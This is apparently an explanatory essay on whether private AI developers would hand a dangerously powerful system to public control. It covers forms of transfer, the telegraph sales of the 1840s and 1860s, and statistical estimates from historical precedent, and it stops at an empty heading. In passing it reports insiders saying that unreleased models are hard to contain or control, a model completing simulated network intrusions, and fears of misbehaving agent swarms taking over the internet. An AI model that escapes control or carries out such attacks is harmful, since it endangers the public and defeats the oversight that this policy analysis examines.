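# Would a private AI developer hand a dangerously powerful system to public control?

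## What handing over an AI system would mean

Handing over an AI system means that the private company that built it gives a public body, such as a government agency, a national laboratory or an international organisation, the power to decide on its development, use or shutdown. The question arises because companies, not states, build the most capable systems. In the United States the leading developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Each trains general-purpose models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each company's managers decide what to train, who can use it and when to withdraw it, within any limits the law sets.

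Some researchers and insiders doubt that this arrangement can last once a system becomes dangerously powerful, meaning that its misuse, theft or escape from control could cause harm on a national or global scale. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four dangers: loss of control over the AI itself, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, and their view that the current course will probably end in catastrophe is among the more pessimistic in the field. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that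 these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. For now the decision belongs to a few executives, and employees told Mills they feared those executives would choose profit over safety.

### Two senses of "expect"

Expecting a company to hand over such a system can mean predicting that it will or believing that it should. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was making a prediction when he said that nationalization (a government's taking ownership of a company or its assets) "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism quoted him. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes a case about what should happen rather than what will. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject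 Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does the same from the opposite side.

Whether a company would hand over its AI system is a separate question from whether it should. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight, yet they think a US government project to build advanced AI would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting bad rule. Someone else might believe that a company owes the public a handover but be certain that it will never make one.

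A forecast of whether a developer would hand over its system depends on incentives, on what the law lets directors do and on how the owners of earlier technologies behaved. Whether to demand that it do so depends on the size of the danger, on what the company has promised and on whether the recipient would manage the system any better. The law also affects the demand. If it forbids directors to hand over the system, it makes little sense to blame them for keeping it, and the demand should be addressed to legislators instead.

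### A scale of transfers

Discussions of "nationalizing AI" tend to conflate several powers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes custody of the system, authority over its release, control of access and the final say. It treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum. Five points along that continuum are enough for most purposes.

| Transfer | What the public body gains | Is it a handover? |
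|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Money | No |
| Access for inspectors | Knowledge of what the system can do | No |
| Veto over release | Power to stop a launch or recall a model | In part |
| Operational control | Decisions on training, use and shutdown | Yes |
| Full ownership | The company or its assets | Yes, if control comes with the title |

OpenAI has offered the first of these. It proposed in 2026 to give the US government 5% of the company, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, but it would not let an official delay a model. Opponents still see such stakes as the start of a takeover. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026) reports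 that the Trump administration's former AI czar warned against Senator Bernie Sanders's equity plan and nationalization together. How much control a stake gives the government depends largely on its voting rights. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* describes small stakes that carry no votes, whereas a large voting stake would belong much further along the scale.

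Governments already routinely inspect private AI systems. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published its own tests of an Anthropic model that the company had not put on general sale. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Inspectors who find something alarming can warn ministers or the public, but the developer may still launch the model. A voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight,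 signed by President Trump and six AI firms in September 2026, gave the government even less power (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A veto is different in kind because it lets someone outside the company say no. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with two company proposals from that year. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one that fails its tests. The US government exercised something close to this power on 12 June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all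 customers to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

A binding veto over release is a partial handover because it gives a public body one real decision. It doesn't cover models that the company keeps for its own engineers, which are the ones that worry Mills's sources most. Anthropic conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

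Government operational control of a leading AI developer has so far appeared only in proposals and scenarios. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. The Cairo Review imagines a national version in which development work is classified, selected models are kept in secure facilities, and officials direct how a company uses its computing capacity. The company could keep its name and shareholders. The clearest AI example of full public ownership is a plan in Schneier on Security to convert OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories under democratic control if financial markets reject them. Even owning every share would not amount to a handover if the government left all decisions to the old managers.

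Power can also shift gradually along this scale, with no single moment of transfer. This is called soft nationalization, in which government control grows through contracts, licensing, testing rules or part-ownership but stops short of a takeover. The Cairo Review judges that the United States is already on this path and will probably stay on it unless there is a crisis or a sudden leap in AI capability.

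### What changes hands

The main part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists what a developer must protect from thieves: the weights, the infrastructure for training and running models, internal development processes, and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods that make training work. A recipient would need all of these, plus staff and contracts.

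A company that hands over a copy of an AI system's weights still has the original. To transfer control, it would also have to delete the original or accept a legal bar on using it.

The computers that run an AI system often belong to another company. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers Mythos Preview to its participants through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic's own service, so a public body taking over the model would have to deal with those firms too. Contracts for chips and electricity, and contracts with customers, raise the same difficulty. If a government acquires the company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and most of its contracts continue. If it acquires the assets instead, each one has to be transferred separately, and the other party to a contract may object.

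People are harder to move than either, because engineers can resign. The June directive barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models, and a state laboratory with citizenship rules might lose the same people for good. The Cairo Review argues that in China, where the state has far more leverage over companies, a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Staff also matter to safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests that had alarmed the government, although the model now refuses harmless programming tasks more often. An agency holding only the weights would have struggled to make that repair.

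The public body's control would also weaken over time. The most advanced models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, according to Schneier on Security. A company that surrendered a model's weights but kept its researchers and data centres could train a successor, leaving the public body with an outdated system. Stolen weights are still dangerous, because a thief who wants to do damage soon needs no research staff and may need only the weights and some rented chips.

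### Consent and payment

Transfers of control differ in how they come about as well as in how much power they move. In a voluntary handover, the company could safely refuse but gives up control anyway, for less than it is worth. In a paid sale, the company could also safely refuse but agrees for the money. Under threat, it consents because refusing would leave it worse off. A seizure doesn't require the company's consent.

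Owners may be paid for an AI system whether they agree to sell it or the government seizes it. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants a seizure with almost no compensation: "Give them $20 and bus fare."

It is hard to tell whether a company is acting voluntarily when it is under threat, because it has reason to present a concession as a gift. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake is an example. The press reports describe it as an attempt to ease growing political pressure in Washington, while Techdirt describes it as the president demanding a cut in return for leaving the company alone. A fair test is whether the company would have made the same offer to a government that had no way to hurt it. Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 clearly fails this test, because the company was obeying a legal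 order whose grounds it disputed, even though it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process.

A forecast of what companies will do of their own accord depends on distinguishing these kinds of transfer. A voluntary handover is evidence that a developer will give up power, and a sale is evidence that it will do so if paid. A transfer made under threat or by force is evidence about the state rather than about the developer's willingness.

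### One dangerous model at each point on the scale

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into most computer networks. This exaggerates a real case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The AI Security Institute then tested the model on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which had 32 steps and which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-guarded one.

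Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It gave 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The company chose the partners and set the terms. It also held discussions with US officials.

If the hypothetical company owed the public only a share of profits, it would issue stock to the Treasury and keep control of every other decision. The Treasury would then have a slight financial interest in selling the system widely, at a time when limiting sales would be more cautious.

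Under inspection, the company would give government testers access to the model and to its own test results. The testers might confirm the danger within days and warn banks and hospitals to update their systems. The company could still launch the model when the review period ended.

Under a veto, the company would submit its evidence and wait for a public agency's decision. The agency in Anthropic's framework could prohibit a deployment or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In some versions it could do this only through a court. The company could contest the decision before a judge. If the agency refused permission, the model would stay on the company's servers, where engineers could use it to help build the next one. The agency also could not order the company to use the model to look for flaws in the electricity grid's software so that they could be fixed.

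Under operational control, the company would give officials authority over who uses the system, when it is trained and when it is shut down, and its engineers would take instructions from them. Officials would choose which networks to examine first, which flaws to disclose and which to keep for espionage. The choice between disclosure and espionage is already a practical one. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

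Full ownership would also require the state to run a business. It would employ the engineers and have to persuade them to stay, pay for chips and power, and decide whether to keep serving the company's ordinary customers. If the state bought only the model, without the staff and data centres, the company could train another with the same skills, and the state might have to negotiate again within a year.

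## The argument that there is no precedent

One reason to doubt that an AI developer would give up control of its own accord is historical. Companies and inventors have built powerful technologies before, and it is hard to name one that willingly put its creation under public control. The argument has no standard published form. A fair reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion:

- Historical premise: no private builder of a very powerful technology has ever willingly surrendered control of it to a public body.
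- Resemblance premise: AI developers are like those builders in the ways that matter.
- Conclusion: nobody should expect an AI developer to hand over a dangerously powerful system willingly.

"Expect" here means "predict". The argument is inductive. Its conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because the first company to do something never has a precedent.

A run of refusals is better evidence if we can explain it. One possible explanation is Karpf's claim, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". If builders kept control because it was profitable, any company in the same position should do the same. A company with different incentives might not, and Karpf thinks regulation can change those incentives.

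Other writers approach the subject from the state's side. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint that makes sweeping claims, Grogan (2026) argues that governments end up with authority over every technology that changes the balance of power between states. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay in the newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), imagines that a private company built the atomic bomb in 1945. The company agrees that the government should eventually take charge of nuclear policy, but for now it offers President Truman only bombs with a kill switch that the company controls. The essay expresses doubt that any president should accept such terms.

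Neither work contradicts the historical premise, because a technology can come under public control without its owner offering it. The no-precedent argument is therefore a reason to think that AI's owners won't volunteer to give it up, but not that AI will stay in private hands.

### Five tests for a true precedent

Whether the historical premise is true depends on what counts as a precedent. A close precedent for the AI case would have to pass five tests.

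To count as a precedent, a technology must have had a private builder. This excludes the atomic bomb, which the US government developed itself. Contractors are harder to classify, because in the United States a company can often patent what it invents with public money, while the government keeps a licence to use the invention.

The technology must have been very powerful, which for a comparison with AI should mean capable of harm on a national scale. Giving away a medicine is generous, but the owner is not handing over something that could be used against the owner.

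For a handover to count as a precedent, the owner must have had a real choice. When the US Navy took over private radio stations in 1917, the owners could not safely refuse, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they were willing to give up control.

Control must have changed hands, not just royalties, so an inventor who merely waived payment would not count.

Finally, the recipient must have been a public body. Releasing a design or a model to everyone free of charge would not count as a handover, because nobody would then control it. Publication may be the best thing to do with a vaccine, but publishing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks would give every attacker that ability.

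Whether insulin counts as a precedent depends on which of these tests apply. In 1923 its discoverers sold their patent rights to the University of Toronto for a dollar each. If a precedent only requires an inventor to give up a valuable technology for the public good, the sale is one, and the historical premise is false. The sale does not contradict the premise if the technology must also be dangerous and the recipient answerable to the public.

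The stricter tests also exclude cases in which owners refused to hand something over. A drug company that kept a lucrative patent was evidence for the argument until the danger test excluded medicines. Stricter tests make the premise more likely to be true, but they leave fewer cases to support it. At the extreme, no private owner of a hydrogen bomb has ever given it to the state. This is true only because no such owner has existed, so it isn't evidence of what one would do.

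The most powerful technologies often cannot serve as precedents for a private handover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) names nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications as technologies that shared AI's transformative potential, and notes that states were involved in all of them. Nuclear weapons and early spaceflight had no private owner who could offer to hand them over or refuse. Telecommunications is a mixed case, because a private company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century.

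The tests can also be abused. A defender of the premise can add a condition whenever a counterexample turns up, and a critic can drop one. The remedy is to choose the tests before looking at the cases and apply them equally to owners who gave up control and those who kept it.

### What zero cases can prove

Suppose the premise holds and there have been no true handovers. The chance of one at the next opportunity can still be estimated with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for short records. If something has happened s times in n opportunities, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no handovers, s is zero and the estimate is 1/(n + 2).

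The rule assumes that each opportunity has the same unknown chance, p, of a handover, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any cases are observed. For a given p, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by that probability makes low values more credible than high ones, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

| Opportunities so far (n) | Chance of a handover next time, if there have been none | The same, if there has been one |
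|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 29% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 3.8% |

The estimate falls as refusals accumulate but never reaches zero. The 50% for n = 0 is the rule's starting assumption, not a finding about companies, and it still has a large influence when n is 2 or 5. Borderline cases matter so much because, as the table shows, accepting one as genuine doubles the estimate.

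Five refusals rule out very little. If each builder had a 45% chance of handing over what it built, all five would still refuse about one time in twenty. Twenty refusals are more informative, but by the same standard they rule out only chances above about 14%.

Laplace's starting assumption is arguably too generous, because it makes a company as likely to give away its main asset as to keep it. Statisticians often use an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 1. It gives about an 8% chance of a handover after five refusals and 2.4% after 20. Someone who already believed that companies very rarely give away power would get a lower figure still, but it would come mostly from that belief and not from the record.

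The main dispute is over how to count opportunities. It is unclear whether an owner whom nobody ever asked had an opportunity, or whether one who kept a technology for 30 years refused once or 30 times. Cases may also be related. Ten companies in the same industry, with similar investors and under the same laws, might all refuse for the same reason, and their ten refusals would then provide little more evidence than one. Under all five tests, n could plausibly be below five.

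The historical record may also be distorted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists possible bias in the surviving record among the method's weaknesses, along with the "n=1 problem", meaning that nuclear weapons are a single case. Bias could make handovers seem either rarer or more common than they were. A smooth early transfer might look in hindsight like a government programme, while an owner who privately decided against a transfer may have left no documents.

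Laplace's estimate is for one decision by one company. If three developers each faced the choice, the chance of at least one handover under the same rule would be 33% after five earlier refusals and 12.5% after 20. These chances are higher than those for any one company, but if only one developer handed over its system, the other two would still control theirs.

### How often governments controlled development

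There is better data on a related question, how often the US government controlled an important technology while its developers were still working on it. One forecasting study uses this data to forecast whether the government will control the first AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The study adapts an unpublished list of technologies from 1880 to 2023 by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, which includes the automobile, the electronic computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus.

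The study defines control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeds. A joint project with a company would qualify if the government held half of the power, but ordinary regulation would not. When a technology had several developers under different arrangements, the study gives the government partial credit, so it counts the computer as one-third government-controlled.

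| Group of technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

"High cost" means the final developer spent a share of the economy equivalent to more than a billion dollars today. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about 0.3% of US output in the mid-1940s. Because training leading AI models is expensive, the study suggests giving the high-cost cases three times the weight of the others, which raises the overall share to 31%. It also combines the wartime and peacetime rates with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The result is about 20% if the next decade is peaceful and about 30% if there is a cold war with China.

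Government employees completed 22% of all the technologies on the list, and government contractors completed another 6%. The study finds no clear decline in government control over time, but it estimates that the US share of research spending among seven large economies fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020.

These differences depend on very few cases. If the government had controlled two of the eight high-cost technologies instead of three, the gap between high-cost and cheaper technologies would almost disappear. Two more government-controlled cases in peacetime would erase the gap between war and peace. The wartime group also covers most of the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so something else about that period could explain the difference.

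The list mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with very specific laboratory techniques, and it leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. It also dates inventions inconsistently, sometimes to a scientific breakthrough and sometimes to a working product. It counts the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation at the time. One critic points out that by the same logic AI would already count as private, because the inventors of neural networks worked with little government involvement. The study presents its results as exploratory, and they are best read as rough indications.

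The more serious limit for the no-precedent argument is that the study measures who controlled development, not what happened afterwards, so the 28% is not the chance that a company will hand over its system. A private technology that later passed to the state by gift, sale or seizure would still count as private. Where the government developed the technology itself, there was no private owner to hand it over.

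The list does help in estimating the number of opportunities. Subtracting the 7.7 government-controlled cases leaves only 19.8 candidates, even though the list is broad. These may include work by universities and foreign governments, and many could not cause harm on a national scale, so probably far fewer would pass all five tests. The list therefore has too few cases to support an estimate as low as 4.5%.

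### Whether AI developers resemble earlier builders

Even a long list of refusals would be poor evidence about AI if its developers were very different from earlier builders. Hatz defends imperfect analogies. In the works she reviews, nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, warnings about failed policies, and examples that make radical proposals easier to discuss. Unlike these uses, the no-precedent argument requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike, because it uses the behaviour of one group of owners to predict the behaviour of another.

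The cost of building AI mostly supports the argument. Grogan collects estimates of what OpenAI's models cost to train, which rise from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. A company that has spent this much of its investors' money has people to repay, whereas an inventor working alone can give up a patent without asking anyone. But the study's 38% figure is tentative evidence that high cost also attracts governments, so it may make a voluntary handover less likely and some form of public control more likely.

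It is less clear whether the ease of copying AI models makes a handover more or less likely. A developer that shares a model keeps the original, so it might offer the government a copy instead of control. Easy copying also makes theft easier. Hatz notes that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. She also cites Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about advanced AI would leak even under that level of security, leaving rivals close behind. A developer that believed this might decide that a handover would achieve little, or that only a state could protect the system.

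AI also has far more uses than a bomb. The same model may find flaws in software and write a customer's reports, so a company could not easily surrender the dangerous part and keep the rest. Nuclear weapons had no ordinary customers, so a handover would be more expensive for an AI developer than the nuclear comparison suggests. This strengthens the argument that there is no precedent.

The speed of AI progress leaves less time for a transfer than there was with nuclear weapons. The first bomb test came in 1945, seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause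 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On that timetable, a company and a government would have to agree on terms within months, with no institution ready to receive the system.

A crisis can also make unusual transfers seem possible. According to research that Hatz summarises, influential figures in the United States seriously considered giving up the country's nuclear monopoly between 1944 and 1951. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. It failed as the Cold War set in, and according to one work in the review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The plan suggests that even an owner who takes the idea of a transfer seriously may fail to find terms that others will accept,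 but it isn't a precedent for a company, because the owner was a state.

AI might also make its owner harder to coerce. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, especially if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Earlier companies faced governments that were plainly stronger. A developer that doubted its own government was stronger would have less reason to make concessions. For now, as Cotra notes, the leading companies are within a few months of one another, which limits what any one of them could do alone.

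The strongest reason to think that AI developers are different is that the people warning about the technology also run the companies building it. Scientists who warned about nuclear weapons did not own them and had nothing to hand over. Leó Szilárd could only try to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and Niels Bohr could only appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control.

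On 30 November 2026, the heads of several of these companies called for limits within hours of one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, contrast this with the long history of businesses fighting restrictions on competition. Amodei suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases, and having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

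These are requests for rules that would bind every company, which is different from offering to give up one's own system. Such rules can even help a leading company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the cost of audits and small ones can't. The warnings may still be sincere, but this objection makes a call for regulation weak evidence that a company would surrender control.

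OpenAI's earlier proposals would also have left companies building and running the systems themselves. In 2023 OpenAI said that the most advanced projects would probably need an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

The warnings make it harder for a company to explain why it should keep control. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already conceded the main premise behind state control. Yet a company can accept that premise and still think itself the safest owner. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends Anthropic's existence on the grounds that a careful company at the front of the industry can pull the others toward better practices. Amodei rejects a general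 halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed that it could build AI safely.

Even stopping would be unusual for a company in the lead, but Anthropic would still control the models and decide whether to restart. So far the company has made smaller sacrifices, pushing back its release schedule and, according to VandeHei and Allen, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

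## Inventors and firms that gave up a technology willingly

The historical premise would be false if even one private builder had willingly given a public body control of a very powerful technology. The two closest cases of owners parting with a working system both involve the electric telegraph. In the United States in the 1840s, the inventor tried to sell the telegraph to the government, which declined. In Britain in 1868, the government agreed to buy it from companies that had at first refused to sell.

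### Morse's offer to the US government

In 1837 the US Treasury asked for advice on setting up a national "system of telegraphs". Of the 18 people who replied, 17 had in mind human signallers passing messages by sight. Samuel Morse proposed sending electrical impulses along a wire. According to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*, he did not want to build a large network himself. He hoped to sell his patent rights to Congress and have the Post Office run the telegraph, as it already ran the mail.

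Morse had three partners to satisfy. According to the Library of Congress, an agreement of 1838 divided the venture into sixteen shares: nine for Morse, four for the congressman Francis O. J. Smith, two for the technician Alfred Vail and one for the scientist Leonard Gale. On 3 March 1843, the last day of its session, Congress voted $30,000 for a trial line. In *The District of Columbia's Part in the Early History of the Telegraph* (Morse, 1900), Morse's son Edward describes him waiting in the Senate gallery that day with 140 bills ahead of his own. The line ran 40 miles from Washington to Baltimore and carried its first message in May 1844.

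In June 1844 and February 1845, Morse and Smith asked Congress to pay to extend the telegraph line to New York, where they expected more customers. Congress refused both times. It also declined to buy the patents, according to *May 24, 1844*, a history page of the US Senate. But it put the existing line under the Post Office, which hired Morse and opened the service to the public on 1 April 1845 (USPS 2025).

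At the end of 1845 Morse offered the telegraph to the government for $100,000. Postmaster General Cave Johnson replied that no rate of postage would make its revenues cover its costs, according to USPS's *Telegraph* (2008). But he urged the government to keep control of the telegraph, which by then he thought the best means of spreading information that anyone had devised. The Post Office sold the government lines in March 1847, and American telegraphy became a private business.

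Morse had good reason to sell to Congress, because venture capital was scarce in the United States and he could hope to find few other buyers. In Britain, by contrast, investors paid £115,000 in 1845 for a large stake in a rival telegraph. Morse's main backers supported a sale to Congress, as did the head of the Patent Office, several leading newspapers and Henry Clay, a presidential candidate in 1844. Invention & Technology questions whether Smith, a shareholder, was sincere in his support. He may have expected to earn more from contracts to build private lines, but admitting this would have lowered the value of his shares.

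Morse's patents were private property, although public money paid for the trial line. He had a real choice, and he wanted to sell to the government. But no sale took place, and the telegraph could not cause harm on a national scale. Buying the patents would also have given the government less control than it seemed, because the Supreme Court later rejected Morse's claim to any device that used electromagnetism to send messages over a distance.

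Morse was willing to give the telegraph up to public control, but the government refused it. A list of completed transfers would count him as an owner who kept his technology, so such lists understate how willing owners have been. Morse is still a poor guide to what AI developers will do, because he turned to the government when he lacked private investors, and AI developers have many.

### Britain's purchase of the telegraph companies

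The British telegraph companies had built a national network with private money, and the largest, the Electric and International Telegraph Company, was paying a 10% annual dividend. Chambers of commerce wanted lower charges, and newspapers resented having to take telegraphed news from the companies' own service. Frank Ives Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, argued that the state would serve more towns.

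John Lewis Ricardo, a founder of the Electric Telegraph Company, was an early supporter of state ownership. In 1861 he told William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, that the government needed the telegraph for diplomacy and defence. By then he no longer had any money in the company.

Those still running the Electric disagreed. When Benjamin Disraeli's government introduced a purchase bill in April 1868, the company's chairman, Robert Grimston, wrote in *The Government and the Telegraphs*, published in The Times, "We are unwilling to sell our property at all." He argued that the bill was "permissive" in name but "really compulsory", because the Postmaster General could buy one of the weaker companies, use public money to cut its prices, and so force the stronger ones to sell cheaply.

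The companies offered to accept regulation instead. According to *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907), a book critical of state ownership, they proposed to merge into one company. Parliament would set its maximum charges, and it could raise its dividend above a set limit only if it also cut those charges. Like the AI executives who called for limits in November 2026, the telegraph companies asked to be regulated but meant to keep their business.

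The two sides then bargained over the price. The government first offered the money the companies had invested, about £2.3 million, plus allowances for future growth and for the compulsory nature of the sale. The companies rejected this offer and another based on their highest recent share prices. The two sides finally agreed on a multiple of annual profit. George Ward Hunt, who was Chancellor at the time, later told the House of Commons that the government had started at 18 years' profits and the companies at 25, and that they had compromised on 20 (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1869 vol 198 cc746-73*).

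*The Telegraph Act, 1868* allowed each of the three main companies to sell if two-thirds of the votes at a special shareholders' meeting approved, and the Postmaster General then had to buy on demand. The price was twenty times the company's net profit in the year to 30 June 1868. This formula would have given little to the United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company, which had struggled to make money, so the Act added the market value of its ordinary shares and compensation for the profits it might have made later. A government buying a loss-making AI developer would have the same difficulty, because a price based only on past profit would give the owners nothing.

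Parliament still had to vote the money in 1869. W. Fowler, an MP who thought the terms far too generous, gave the Commons these figures:

| Company | Capital | Purchase price | Price per £1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric and International | £1,240,000 | £2,900,000 | £2.34 |
| British and Irish Magnetic | £534,000 | £1,243,000 | £2.33 |
| Reuter's | £266,000 | £726,000 | £2.73 |
| United Kingdom | £350,000 | £562,000 | £1.61 |
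| London and Provincial | £65,000 | £60,000 | £0.92 |

Fowler's comparison exaggerates the companies' gain, because a profitable business is usually worth more than the capital its owners put in. Share prices are a better guide. A £100 share in the Electric rose by two-thirds, from £153 in January 1868 to £255 in July 1869, partly because profits were growing. W. H. Smith, an MP and a director of a telegraph company, told the Commons that the Electric had earned £171,843 in 1868, so the price was only about 17 times that year's profit.

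According to Meyer, six companies claimed about £7 million, and the government agreed to pay them about £5.7 million in all. Hansard's *HL Deb 03 August 1869 vol 198 cc1135-7* records that the House of Lords heard a lower total of £5.22 million. Most of the wires ran along railway tracks, and the railways also wanted payment for their rights. Meyer infers that they eventually received £2 million or more, while the government had forecast £700,000. The Post Office took over the telegraphs on 5 February 1870.

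Parliament had set aside about £7 million for the whole telegraph scheme, roughly a tenth of the British government's annual spending at the time. At its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI would cost about 12% of annual US federal spending, before any premium. Buying one leading developer would therefore be very expensive, but it would take a similar share of government spending to what Britain set aside for the telegraph.

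It is hard to tell how willing the sellers were, because everyone who described the sale had a reason to call it forced. Smith said the companies had agreed "very reluctantly", which is what a seller defending a high price would say. Hunt called the sale "compulsory", which helped justify the sum he had promised. Grimston wrote before the two sides had agreed a price, when a show of reluctance could raise it.

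The companies' conduct is better evidence. They turned down two offers and accepted a third, so they objected partly to the price. But staying private would probably have meant competing with the Post Office. Scudamore told a parliamentary committee that the state could build its own network, though only as a last resort. The companies sold under threat, but the high price probably did more than the threat to win their consent.

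The payment also silenced the people best placed to criticise the deal. At least 25 interests had petitioned against the bill, and Scudamore told the committee that he had since settled with all but one of them. With no opposing lawyers left, its members had to cross-examine the government's witnesses themselves. A government that bought an AI developer on generous terms could likewise lose the witnesses who knew most about the system's faults.

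The companies took less care of the network because they expected to sell it. They invested very little new capital after 1865, and the Post Office later spent about £500,000 repairing wear from 1868 and 1869, although the price had allowed for it. An AI developer that expected a buyout might similarly cut work that would benefit only the next owner, including security.

Parliament also had to stop the sellers from starting again, so it gave the Post Office a monopoly. Robert Lowe, Chancellor in the government that took office in December 1868, disliked the "immense price" but argued that the state should at least get the whole business for it. Some MPs objected to a monopoly over inventions that did not yet exist, and it did later extend to the telephone and wireless. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000) concludes that Britain's state telegraph was cheap and accessible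 but soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone industry. A similar ban could stop an AI developer from training a replacement for a model it had sold, but it would have to cover systems that nobody had designed yet.

The British sale of telegraph companies gave a public body full control of a technology that private companies had built. It falls short as a precedent because the owners' choice was only partly free and because the telegraph, though useful to an army, could not devastate a country.

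### Szilárd's secret patent

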